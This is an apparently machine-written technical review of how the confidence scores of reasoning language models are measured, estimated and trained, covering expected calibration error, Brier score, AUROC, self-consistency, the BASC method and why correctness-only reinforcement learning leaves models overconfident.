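# Testing the Confidence of Reasoning Models: Selective Prediction, Simulated Decisions and Distribution Shift

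## What calibrated confidence is and why it is tested through decisions

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, so researchers attach a confidence score to each answer, a number from 0 to 1 meant to be the probability that the answer is correct. If the score is trustworthy, a person can accept an answer scored 0.95 and check one scored 0.3, or pass that question to someone else. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog et al., 2026) gives the example of clinical triage. If a model has low confidence on most of its errors, a clinician can review the doubtful cases, but a model with the same high confidence in every case can put a life-threatening case in the queue behind a routine one.

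The problem is older than language models. Weather forecasters face it whenever they announce a 70% chance of rain, and one of the standard measures comes from Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on verifying such forecasts. In machine learning, most recent papers cite *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which found that the image and document classifiers of its day had poorly calibrated confidence, unlike the networks of a decade earlier.

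### The definition

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write one response as a triple $(r, a, c)$: the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. An automatic checker compares $a$ with a reference answer and returns $Z = 1$ if it is correct and $Z = 0$ if not. The number $c$ may be text that the model itself writes, or something a second program computes; the definition is the same. Writing $C$ for the confidence of a randomly drawn response, the scores are calibrated if

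$$P(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value $c$ that occurs. Of all the answers with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. This is a property of a collection of answers. One answer is simply right or wrong, so no single score of 0.8 can be shown to be miscalibrated. The property also depends on which questions are in the collection, which is why calibration can fail when the data change.

Language models sample their text at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates two things a confidence score might estimate: whether this particular response is correct, and how often the model would get the question right over many runs. Even among questions where one sampled response was wrong, the long-run success rate ranged from 0 to 1. The long-run rate is the better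 guide to how many attempts to make at a question. But someone deciding whether to use a particular answer needs the probability that it is correct, and the measures below concern that probability.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest check of calibration is a reliability diagram, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, and points below it show overconfidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) includes one covering 36 combinations of model and dataset. Scores based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words were consistently overconfident. Scores that the model wrote out as text were only loosely related to accuracy.

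Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the picture into a number. With $N$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence. Suppose 60 answers out of 100 have an average confidence of 0.95 and 80% of them are right, while the other 40 average 0.6 and half are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. This version, with absolute gaps, is ECE1. ECE2 takes the root of the weighted mean squared gap, so large gaps count for more.

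The number depends on the bins, and papers choose them differently. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses 20 bins of equal width, Wang and colleagues use 10, and Zollo and colleagues use 12 bins with equal numbers of answers in each. A difference of a point or two between papers may therefore reflect only the choice of bins.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

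$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

Suppose a model reports confidence $c$ in an answer that has probability $p$ of being right. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected squared error, the average of $(c - z)^2$, is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$. The first term doesn't depend on $c$, and the second is zero only at $c = p$, so reporting the true probability minimizes the expected error. A measure with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking measures lack it. For example, when $p = 0.7$, the expected absolute error $|c - z|$ is $0.7 - 0.4c$, which is lowest when the model reports 1.0 instead of 0.7.

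The same identity splits the Brier score into three parts. Group the answers by confidence, so that $n_k$ answers share the value $c_k$ and a fraction $o_k$ of them are right, and let $\bar{o}$ be the accuracy overall. Inside each group the mean squared error is $(c_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1 - o_k)$. Averaged over the groups, $o_k(1-o_k)$ equals $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$ minus the spread of the $o_k$ around $\bar{o}$, which is the usual division of a variance into a part within groups and a part between them. So

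$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(c_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability measures miscalibration (it is ECE2 squared, with these groups as the bins), and lower is better. Resolution is larger when high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. It is about 0.05 for a model with 95% accuracy and 0.25 for one with 50%, so Brier scores from an easy dataset and a hard one are not directly comparable.

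### Calibration without discrimination

A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because all its answers fall into one bin where accuracy equals confidence. But its confidence scores can't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong, because every answer has the same score.

The flat model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, while random ranking and the flat model both score 0.5.

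A two-level model is also right 70% of the time, but it assigns 0.9 to half its answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.5 to the other half, of which 50% are right. Its ECE is zero too, but its AUROC is 0.74, and its Brier score is 0.17, against 0.21 for the flat model. The difference in Brier score is entirely due to resolution. A model can also discriminate without being calibrated. Halving every score of the two-level model leaves its AUROC at 0.74, because the order of the scores has not changed, but raises its ECE to 0.35.

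Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) showed this more generally with a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty $d$ between 0 and 1 and generated ten answers per question, each answer having probability $1 - d$ of being correct. They then compared four ways of producing a score. The table gives their results for ECE, AUROC and Brier, along with reliability and resolution values calculated from the set-up. Uncertainty is 0.25 in every row.

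| Score attached to each answer | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's actual correctness | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The question's success rate, $1-d$ | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.08 |
| A random 1 or 0, with chance $1-d$ of a 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The constant 0.5 ties with a perfect oracle on ECE because ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so a trivial score can minimize it. The score in the second row depends only on how hard the question is, not on the answer, yet it reaches an AUROC of 0.83. Xia and colleagues regard such scores as uninformative in practice. That seems too harsh when the task is to skip questions a model will probably get wrong, since this depends largely on knowing which questions are hard. But such a score cannot help anyone choose between two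 different answers to the same question.

### The benchmarks and their marking rules

All these measures depend on $Z$, which records whether an answer is correct, so every dataset needs a rule for judging correctness. The table gives the usual rules for eight datasets that are used repeatedly in this research.

| Dataset | Questions | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems in arithmetic | The same number as the reference |
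| PolyMath | Mathematics problems in many languages | An exact match with the reference |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | A mathematically equivalent expression |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | A match with the reference or a listed alias, or a language model's verdict that it matches |
| SciQ | School-level science questions | A text match with the reference |
| WebQuestions | Short questions with answers in Freebase, a database of facts | A match with the listed answer or answers |
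| SimpleQA | Short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models | A grading model's verdict that it agrees with the reference |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | The right option |

A model's measured calibration depends on the rule for marking its answers correct. Zollo and colleagues accept a WebQuestions answer if it contains the reference text or the reference text contains it, while Wang and colleagues require an exact match with the set of listed answers. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that both groups tested, scored 44% under the lenient rule and 22% under the strict one. The prompts also differed, so the marking rules may not explain the whole gap, but on GSM8K, where the answer is a number, the two groups' figures are within a point of each other (95.0% and 94.4%). At these WebQuestions accuracies, a model that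 gave every answer a confidence of 0.9 would have an ECE of 0.46 in the first paper and 0.68 in the second. Formatting can also affect the score, because Zollo and colleagues tell the model to put its final answer in a marked box and count a response without one as wrong.

### Why a low ECE is cheap on easy benchmarks

If a model gives every answer a confidence near 0.85, its ECE is at most about 0.15 on any dataset where its accuracy is between 70% and 100%. That looks tolerable, and at 85% accuracy the ECE looks excellent, even though the confidence score carries no information about any individual answer. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists among the known limitations of ECE that uniformly high confidence yields deceptively low values when accuracy is high.

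Real models come close to this extreme case. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models on a set of mathematics problems and examined the confidence written in each response. Most responses gave one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% gave a value below 0.5.

In their results, Qwen3-8B before any further training is right 94% of the time on GSM8K, with an ECE of 3.35%, and 22% of the time on WebQuestions, with an ECE of 71.8%. ECE is much higher on WebQuestions because accuracy is much lower there while confidence stays high. The model is about equally mediocre on both datasets at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.67, so the GSM8K ECE alone would make it look like a better judge of its own answers than it is. Even on GSM8K, the confidence scores add very little, since their Brier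 score is 0.052 and a constant equal to the model's accuracy would get 0.053.

Zollo and colleagues checked for the same effect by plotting ECE against accuracy over their 36 combinations. The models were much less accurate on the question-answering datasets than on mathematics, and their average ECE was higher. It was 0.401 compared with 0.135 for written confidence, and 0.293 compared with 0.102 for scores from word probabilities.

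Choosing a model by its ECE can also lead to the wrong choice. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Wang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B that reached an ECE of 2.3% but an AUROC of only 0.59, because its confidence clustered around its accuracy. Another version, with an extra stage of fine-tuning, had an AUROC of 0.76 but an ECE of 13.6%. The Brier score was also better for the first version (0.133 against 0.165), because the second version's better ranking did not make up for its worse calibration and slightly lower accuracy. Which version is preferable depends on how the scores will be used.

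### Two tests in use

Researchers therefore also test confidence scores by acting on them. In one test, called abstention or selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and the researcher counts how many questions it answers and how many of those answers are wrong. With the flat model, any threshold keeps either every answer, at a 30% error rate, or none. With the two-level model, a threshold of 0.6 keeps half the answers and cuts the error rate to 10%. If all the scores were halved, halving the threshold would give the same results, because abstention depends only on the order of the scores. Zollo and colleagues add a check that does depend on calibration, comparing the average confidence of the answers kept, and of those withheld, with the actual accuracy of each group. They do this because a person setting the threshold wants to know in advance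 what error rate to expect.

The other test is decision-making, in which the confidence scores are used to make a choice with stated gains and losses. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and not answering earns 0. Answering then gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 75%. A decision-maker who trusts the two-level model's scores answers half the questions and earns an average of 0.3 points per question. If the scores are halved, their ranking is unchanged, but none reaches 0.75, so the decision-maker answers nothing and earns 0. If they are inflated to 0.99 and 0.95, the decision-maker answers everything and loses an average of 0.2 points per question. The flat model earns nothing here either, despite its perfect ECE, because its score is always 0.7. In experiments, a fixed rule like this one can stand in for the decision-maker.

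## Obtaining a confidence score without retraining the model

A decision rule of this kind requires a confidence score. Developers can get one without changing the model's weights by using the probabilities the model computes while writing, its statements about its own certainty, the agreement among repeated answers, or its internal activations. The scores that take the least compute are badly calibrated, and the most informative one can take a hundred times as much compute as the answer itself.

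### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response, which shrinks toward zero as the response gets longer. The usual score is therefore the geometric mean of the $T$ token probabilities, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}$. The model doesn't have to generate anything beyond the response, but the developer needs access to the token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

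Long reasoning dilutes the effect of the most important tokens on this score. Qwen3-8B averaged 1,741 tokens per answer on the question-answering datasets that Zollo and colleagues used, and most of those tokens have little bearing on whether the answer is right. A 1,000-token response with a probability of 0.95 at every token scores 0.950. If the probability drops to 0.2 at the five tokens where the model picks a name or a date, the response still scores 0.943.

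An obvious remedy is to count only the tokens of the final answer. But by the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, the reasoning has usually stated it already. Write $x$ for the question and $r$ for a chain of reasoning. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ is an average over all the chains it might write,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r),$$

whereas the answer tokens give only $P(a \mid x, r)$ for the one chain it did write. Suppose a model arrives at 12 in 60% of its runs and at 15 in the other 40%. Once a chain has ended in "so the total is 15", the model is almost certain to write 15 next, so both answers get a score near 1.

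*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a pre-registered plan to compute ECE from token probabilities failed because of this problem. For two datasets, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) works around it by interrupting the model after 95% of its reasoning, forcing a one-token answer and reading the probabilities there. The model has normally settled on an answer by then, so this probably solves only part of the problem. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) finds that four scores built from token probabilities are above 0.8 whether or not the answer is right, while agreement among five samples ranges from 0.14 to 0.75. In Zollo and colleagues' experiments, the answer-only score did worse than the diluted score it was meant to improve on, with an ECE of 0.296 against 0.197 and an AUROC of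 0.622 against 0.655.

Another approach is to score the finished response by the probabilities that the base model assigns to it. The base model is the version before any training in reasoning or conversation, and base models tend to be better calibrated. Zollo and colleagues tried this with five Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-8B, the base model's probabilities over the whole response had an average AUROC of 0.37, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Zollo and colleagues suggest that this is because long chains of reasoning are too unlike the base model's training text.

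### Verbalized confidence

Verbalized confidence is the number a model writes when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right. It requires no access to the model's internals. A prompt can ask for it in the same response as the answer, which adds only a few tokens, or in a second turn, where a reasoning model may write another full reasoning chain before it gives a number. Zollo and colleagues used a second turn. To give the method a fair chance, they tried ten prompts, five written by GPT-5.2 and five by Gemini 3, on a subset of their models and datasets. The wording made little difference. ECE stayed between 0.195 and 0.227, and AUROC between 0.61 and 0.65.

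What a confidence score measures depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before the reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards concerns the particular answer it gave.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Self-consistency is the probability that an independent run of the model gives the same final answer. For a question $x$ and answer $a$ it is

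$$s(x, a) = P(A' \equiv a \mid x),$$

where $A'$ is the answer from a fresh run and $\equiv$ means that the two answers match. This is the average over chains of reasoning that the answer tokens miss. In the example above, 12 has a self-consistency of 0.6 and 15 has 0.4. Matching is simple for numbers. For short factual answers, Zollo and colleagues use a small language model that judges whether each answer implies the other, which adds at most 3% to the cost of a response.

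The extra runs take a lot of computation because each one is a full chain of reasoning. The natural estimate of $s$ is the share of $m$ extra runs that agree, and its standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/m}$. For $s = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.05 with 100 runs and 0.25 with four.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three confidence scores computed from repeated runs of three open models on 17 tasks. The scores were the share of runs that gave the most common answer, the average verbalized confidence of those runs, and the plain average of the two. The table gives their AUROCs.

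| Tasks | Verbalized, 1 run | Verbalized, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Two runs scored with both agreement and verbalized confidence beat eight runs scored with either signal alone. A likely reason is that agreement between two runs can take only two values, so most answers tie, and the verbalized numbers break the ties. Del and colleagues measured only ranking because they considered neither signal's scale trustworthy, so their results don't show whether the combined score is calibrated.

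### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, that turns a hidden state into a probability that the answer is right. Using a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the hidden state while writing its answer. But building one normally requires the model's weights and a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and developers have to refit the probe when they change the model.

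### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

Verbalized confidence is the easiest score to obtain from a commercial model, so it matters whether long reasoning makes it more trustworthy. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, argue that it does. They compared six reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with non-reasoning counterparts from the same four model families, on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Each model had to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and then pick one of ten classes, from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0). In 33 of the 36 comparisons the reasoning model had both the better Brier score and the better AUROC. (The main results for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical, probably through a copying error. Leaving one of them out makes it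 27 of 30.)

Higher accuracy can't explain the whole gain in calibration, because the gain also appears on trivia questions, where reasoning barely changes accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning written by its larger model R1. It got 73% of TriviaQA right with an ECE of 0.042. The ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 72% right with an ECE of 0.129, and put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence classes.

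Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause by editing R1-Distill's reasoning and asking again for an answer and a confidence. When they removed the detours and second thoughts, leaving only the steps that led directly to the answer, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, close to the 0.150 measured without reasoning. Removing only the passage in which the model assesses its own confidence raised ECE to 0.063. Showing non-reasoning models three examples of slow, self-correcting reasoning improved their calibration. For the open model GLM-4, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Appending "Wait" to make a reasoning model continue brought no consistent gain.

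*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found the same improvement on reasoning problems but not on obscure facts. It compared ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces and versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and on SimpleQA. The last column also includes FreshQA, a second factual benchmark.

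| Model | Training | GPQA-Diamond ECE | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | Factual questions not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 0.411 | 0.623 | 5.3% | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning traces | 0.217 | 0.702 | 7.3% | 76 |
| Skywork-32B | Traces, then reinforcement learning | 0.174 | 0.624 | 6.8% | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 0.354 | 0.515 | 21.4% | 480 |
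| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.082 | 0.324 | 29.7% | 81 |

The last column complicates the comparison because Zeng and colleagues computed ECE only over attempted questions, and the ordinary 32B model declined thousands that the reasoning models answered. R1-Distill got just 3.7% of those right. On the factual questions that both models attempted, the gap in ECE was smaller, 0.640 against 0.591. Part of the harm from reasoning was therefore that the models declined fewer of the questions they couldn't answer, and declining is itself a kind of confidence signal.

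Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models through their commercial interfaces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models' stated confidence was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers. For two of the models, the researchers also varied the amount of reasoning. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more. For questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, ECE equals the average confidence, since none of the answers is right. This average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

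They also gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws and state a new confidence. This requires a second chain of reasoning. It improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, mostly on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mei and colleagues tested no non-reasoning models, and a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart while still being overconfident. The other two studies conflict more sharply. Both compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and they got opposite results on factual questions. The questions were very different, though. R1-Distill answered 73% of TriviaQA correctly but only 7% of SimpleQA. Reconsidering an answer can help a model choose between two names it partly remembers, but not if it never learned the fact.

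The format in which the model stated its confidence also mattered. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a probability instead of one of their ten named classes, R1-Distill lost most of its calibration advantage over the ordinary model. Its ECE was 0.184 against 0.195 on TriviaQA, and slightly worse, at 0.380 against 0.374, on NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous factual questions. Its AUROC was still clearly higher on both, at 0.81 against 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.77 against 0.67 on NonambigQA.

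The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that reasoning often improves the ranking of answers by stated confidence, and that it improves calibration on questions a model can work out, but not reliably on obscure facts. These three studies tested no models newer than spring 2025. Zollo and colleagues included some later ones, and their average ECE for verbalized confidence was still 0.268.

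### Learning self-consistency from pairs of answers

Self-consistency needs no labels, but running the model a hundred times per answer takes too much compute for most uses. Zollo and colleagues' method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), does the extra runs in a preparation stage, where it needs only two responses per question.

The two responses amount to one flip of a biased coin. Call the first answer the anchor and the second, independent one the probe, and let $B = 1$ if they match and $B = 0$ if they don't. If the anchor's self-consistency is $S$, then $B$ equals 1 with probability $S$. One flip says very little about $S$ for that question. But take 100 questions whose anchors all have $S = 0.7$. About 70 of the pairs will match, with a standard error of about 5, so the pooled flips pin down the 0.7 as well as 100 probes of a single question would. In general,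 for any score $U$ computed from the anchor,

$$E[B \mid U] = E[S \mid U].$$

The average of the flips among answers with the same score estimates their average self-consistency, even though $S$ remains unknown for each answer. The full procedure has five steps.

1. Collect unlabelled questions of the kind the model will face, and split them in half. The experiments used 400 per dataset.
2. For each question in the first half, generate an anchor and a probe, record $B$, and save the hidden state at the anchor's last token.
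3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts $B$ from the hidden state $H$. It minimizes the log loss, $-B \log f - (1-B)\log(1-f)$, where $f$ is the prediction. Like the Brier score, the log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the best possible prediction is $E[S \mid H]$, although the training data contain only zeros and ones.
4. Freeze this model. For each question in the second half, generate an anchor and a probe, compute the anchor's score $U$, and fit an isotonic regression from $U$ to $B$.
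5. In use, generate a single answer, compute its score, and report the value that the isotonic regression gives for it.

Zollo and colleagues call this version BASC-L. A simpler version, BASC-TP, skips steps 2 and 3 and uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities as $U$, so all 400 questions go into the isotonic fit. Both versions need 800 responses during preparation but no extra ones when in use. For models whose internals are hidden, a variant of BASC-L computes the vectors with a small separate model, Gemma-3-4B, and performs almost identically.

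### A pooling example

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error. The standard algorithm sorts the answers by score and starts with each in its own block. Whenever a block's average is higher than the next block's, the algorithm merges the two and gives every member the pooled average. The example below applies the algorithm to eight invented answers.

| Score $U$ | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
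|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match $B$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted confidence | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The second answer matched its probe and the third did not, so the averages fall from 1 to 0 and the algorithm pools them at 0.5. The fourth did not match either, so adding it lowers the pool's average to 0.33. The algorithm pools the fifth, sixth and seventh in the same way, at 0.67. A new answer with a score of 0.84 is closest to the one at 0.86, so it takes that answer's confidence, 0.67.

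The raw scores average 0.75 although only half the pairs match. The fit corrects this overconfidence, bringing the average down to exactly 0.5. It also reduces eight distinct scores to four, so some answers that had different scores now tie. The lowest and highest fitted values, 0 and 1, are each based on one answer, which shows how rough the method is on a small sample.

### The guarantee and its limits

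BASC has a guarantee based on a theorem that Rossellini, Barber and colleagues proved in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026). Every fitted value is the average of a block of zeros and ones, so it is a fraction whose denominator is at most the size of the block. Only a few different fractions have small denominators, so many different fitted values would require many large blocks, and there are too few questions to fill them. With $n$ questions there can be at most about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ distinct values. For $n = 200$ the exact maximum is 31.

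Few blocks means that a typical block averages many outcomes, and its average is then close to the true rate for new answers. With $k$ blocks, the total sampling error is of order $\sqrt{k \log n / n}$. Substituting $k \approx n^{2/3}$ gives the bound. Writing $C$ for the reported confidence,

$$E\bigl[\,\lvert E[S \mid C] - C \rvert\,\bigr] = O_p\!\left(n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}\right),$$

which means that the calibration error stays, with high probability, below a constant times the expression on the right. Rossellini and colleagues proved this for binary outcomes such as $B$. Zollo and colleagues carried it over to $S$, which nobody observes, by noting that $B$ and $S$ have the same average among answers with a given confidence.

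The theorem makes few assumptions. The questions used for the isotonic fit and those encountered in use must be independent draws from the same source, and the score must come from separate data. The theorem holds even if the score is poor and self-consistency does not rise with it.

However, the bound shrinks slowly as the number of questions grows. With 200 questions, $n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}$ is 0.95 before multiplying by the constant, and a calibration error cannot exceed 1. Halving the factor $n^{-1/6}$ takes 64 times as many questions. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight at the sizes they used, so the practical evidence for BASC comes from its measured results.

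More importantly, the guarantee concerns self-consistency, and users care about correctness. With $Z$ again recording whether the answer is correct,

$$\lvert E[Z \mid C] - C \rvert \;\le\; \lvert E[S \mid C] - C \rvert + \lvert E[Z - S \mid C] \rvert.$$

Adding unlabelled questions shrinks the first term on the right but not the second. Suppose a model makes the same mistake across runs, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 have a self-consistency of 0.8 but are right only 60% of the time. Collecting more pairs will not reduce this error of 0.2, and the developer cannot detect it without labels. The guarantee also stops holding when the questions in use come from a different source, and it does not cover ranking, since a constant score can satisfy it.

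### Results on matching data

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open models from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families on GSM8K and PolyMath, and six of them also on SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, for a total of 36 model-dataset combinations. For each combination, they drew 1,000 questions, used 40% for calibration and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The calibration and test questions therefore come from the same dataset. ECE and AUROC in the table refer to correctness, not self-consistency.

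| Score | Extra responses per answer in use | ECE1 | Brier | AUROC | ECE1, mathematics | ECE1, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole response | 0 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 | 0.102 | 0.293 |
| Token probability, answer only | 0 | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 | 0.147 | 0.445 |
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 | 0.135 | 0.401 |
| BASC-L, two samples | 0 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 | 0.046 | 0.119 |
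| BASC-L, five samples | 0 | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 | 0.045 | 0.123 |
| BASC-TP | 0 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 | 0.045 | 0.094 |
| Self-consistency, 100 samples | 100 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 | 0.037 | 0.144 |
| BASC's two stages with correctness labels | 0 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 | 0.038 | 0.064 |

BASC-L with two samples has less than half the ECE of token probability. Taking five samples per question in the logistic stage improves the ranking but not the calibration. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the logistic regression to all 400 questions and omitted the separate isotonic stage, ECE was about twice as high. Regressions they trained directly on per-question estimates of self-consistency were less well calibrated than BASC-L, even with ten times as many responses.

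Labels would still help, mainly on question answering, where they lower ECE from 0.119 to 0.064. On mathematics the difference is less than a point. The second term of the inequality suggests a larger gap on question answering because self-consistency predicts correctness poorly on those datasets, with an ECE of 0.144 even from 100 samples.

BASC-L has a lower ECE than the 100-sample self-consistency it is meant to predict. This may be because its coarser scores group answers whose self-consistency overstates their chance of being right with answers whose self-consistency understates it, so the errors partly cancel within each bin. Such cancelling does not improve AUROC, on which the 100 samples score much higher (0.836 against 0.685). They also rank answers better than the version with labels, so these probes extract much less information about correctness from one response than a hundred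 responses provide.

BASC-TP is the best calibrated of the methods without labels but one of the worst at ranking. Both results follow from its isotonic fit, which can change scores and create ties but can't reverse the order of two answers. Its ranking is therefore nearly the same as that of raw token probability, with an AUROC of 0.647 against 0.655. The fit improves calibration by correcting the overall level of the scores. On a hard dataset, the raw scores are far too high, so the fit lowers them to match the average rate at which the model's answers agree with each other, estimated from the 400 pairs. Token probability separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly, which gives little basis for moving the corrected scores far from that average. They therefore resemble the scores of the flat model, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.7.

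BASC-TP has a slightly worse Brier score than BASC-L (0.167 against 0.162) despite its lower ECE, which suggests lower resolution. BASC-TP is the better and simpler choice for someone who only wants to know what share of a batch of answers to trust. It helps little in deciding which of those answers to check, so Zollo and colleagues used BASC-L in their test of abstention.

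## Training reasoning models to report calibrated confidence

Developers who train reasoning models usually have correctness labels, which BASC does not use. The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model writes several responses to each question, and a checker grades them. An algorithm such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then raises the probability of the responses that scored above the group's average. RLVR makes models more accurate but leaves them overconfident, so several groups have modified the training to use the same labels to teach models to report calibrated confidence.

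### Why a correctness reward leads to overconfidence

RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 on average, so training favours guessing over admitting uncertainty. Any confidence the model states with its answer has no effect on the reward, so a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the stated confidence is 0.99 or 0.1.

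Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that the reward favours certainty when confidence is taken from token probabilities. Suppose that, after the model has reasoned, option A has a 70% chance of being right and option B has 30%. If the model picks A with probability $u$, its expected reward is $0.7u + 0.3(1-u) = 0.3 + 0.4u$, which is highest at $u = 1$. Picking A with probability 0.7, to match its chance of being right, gives an expected reward of 0.58, compared with 0.70 for always picking A.

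Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model was right more often, not because it became less confident. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, and that sum rose from 0.93 to 1.00. The trained model's Brier score was also 0.37, the same as if it had always stated a confidence of 1, and its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence could not help anyone find its errors.

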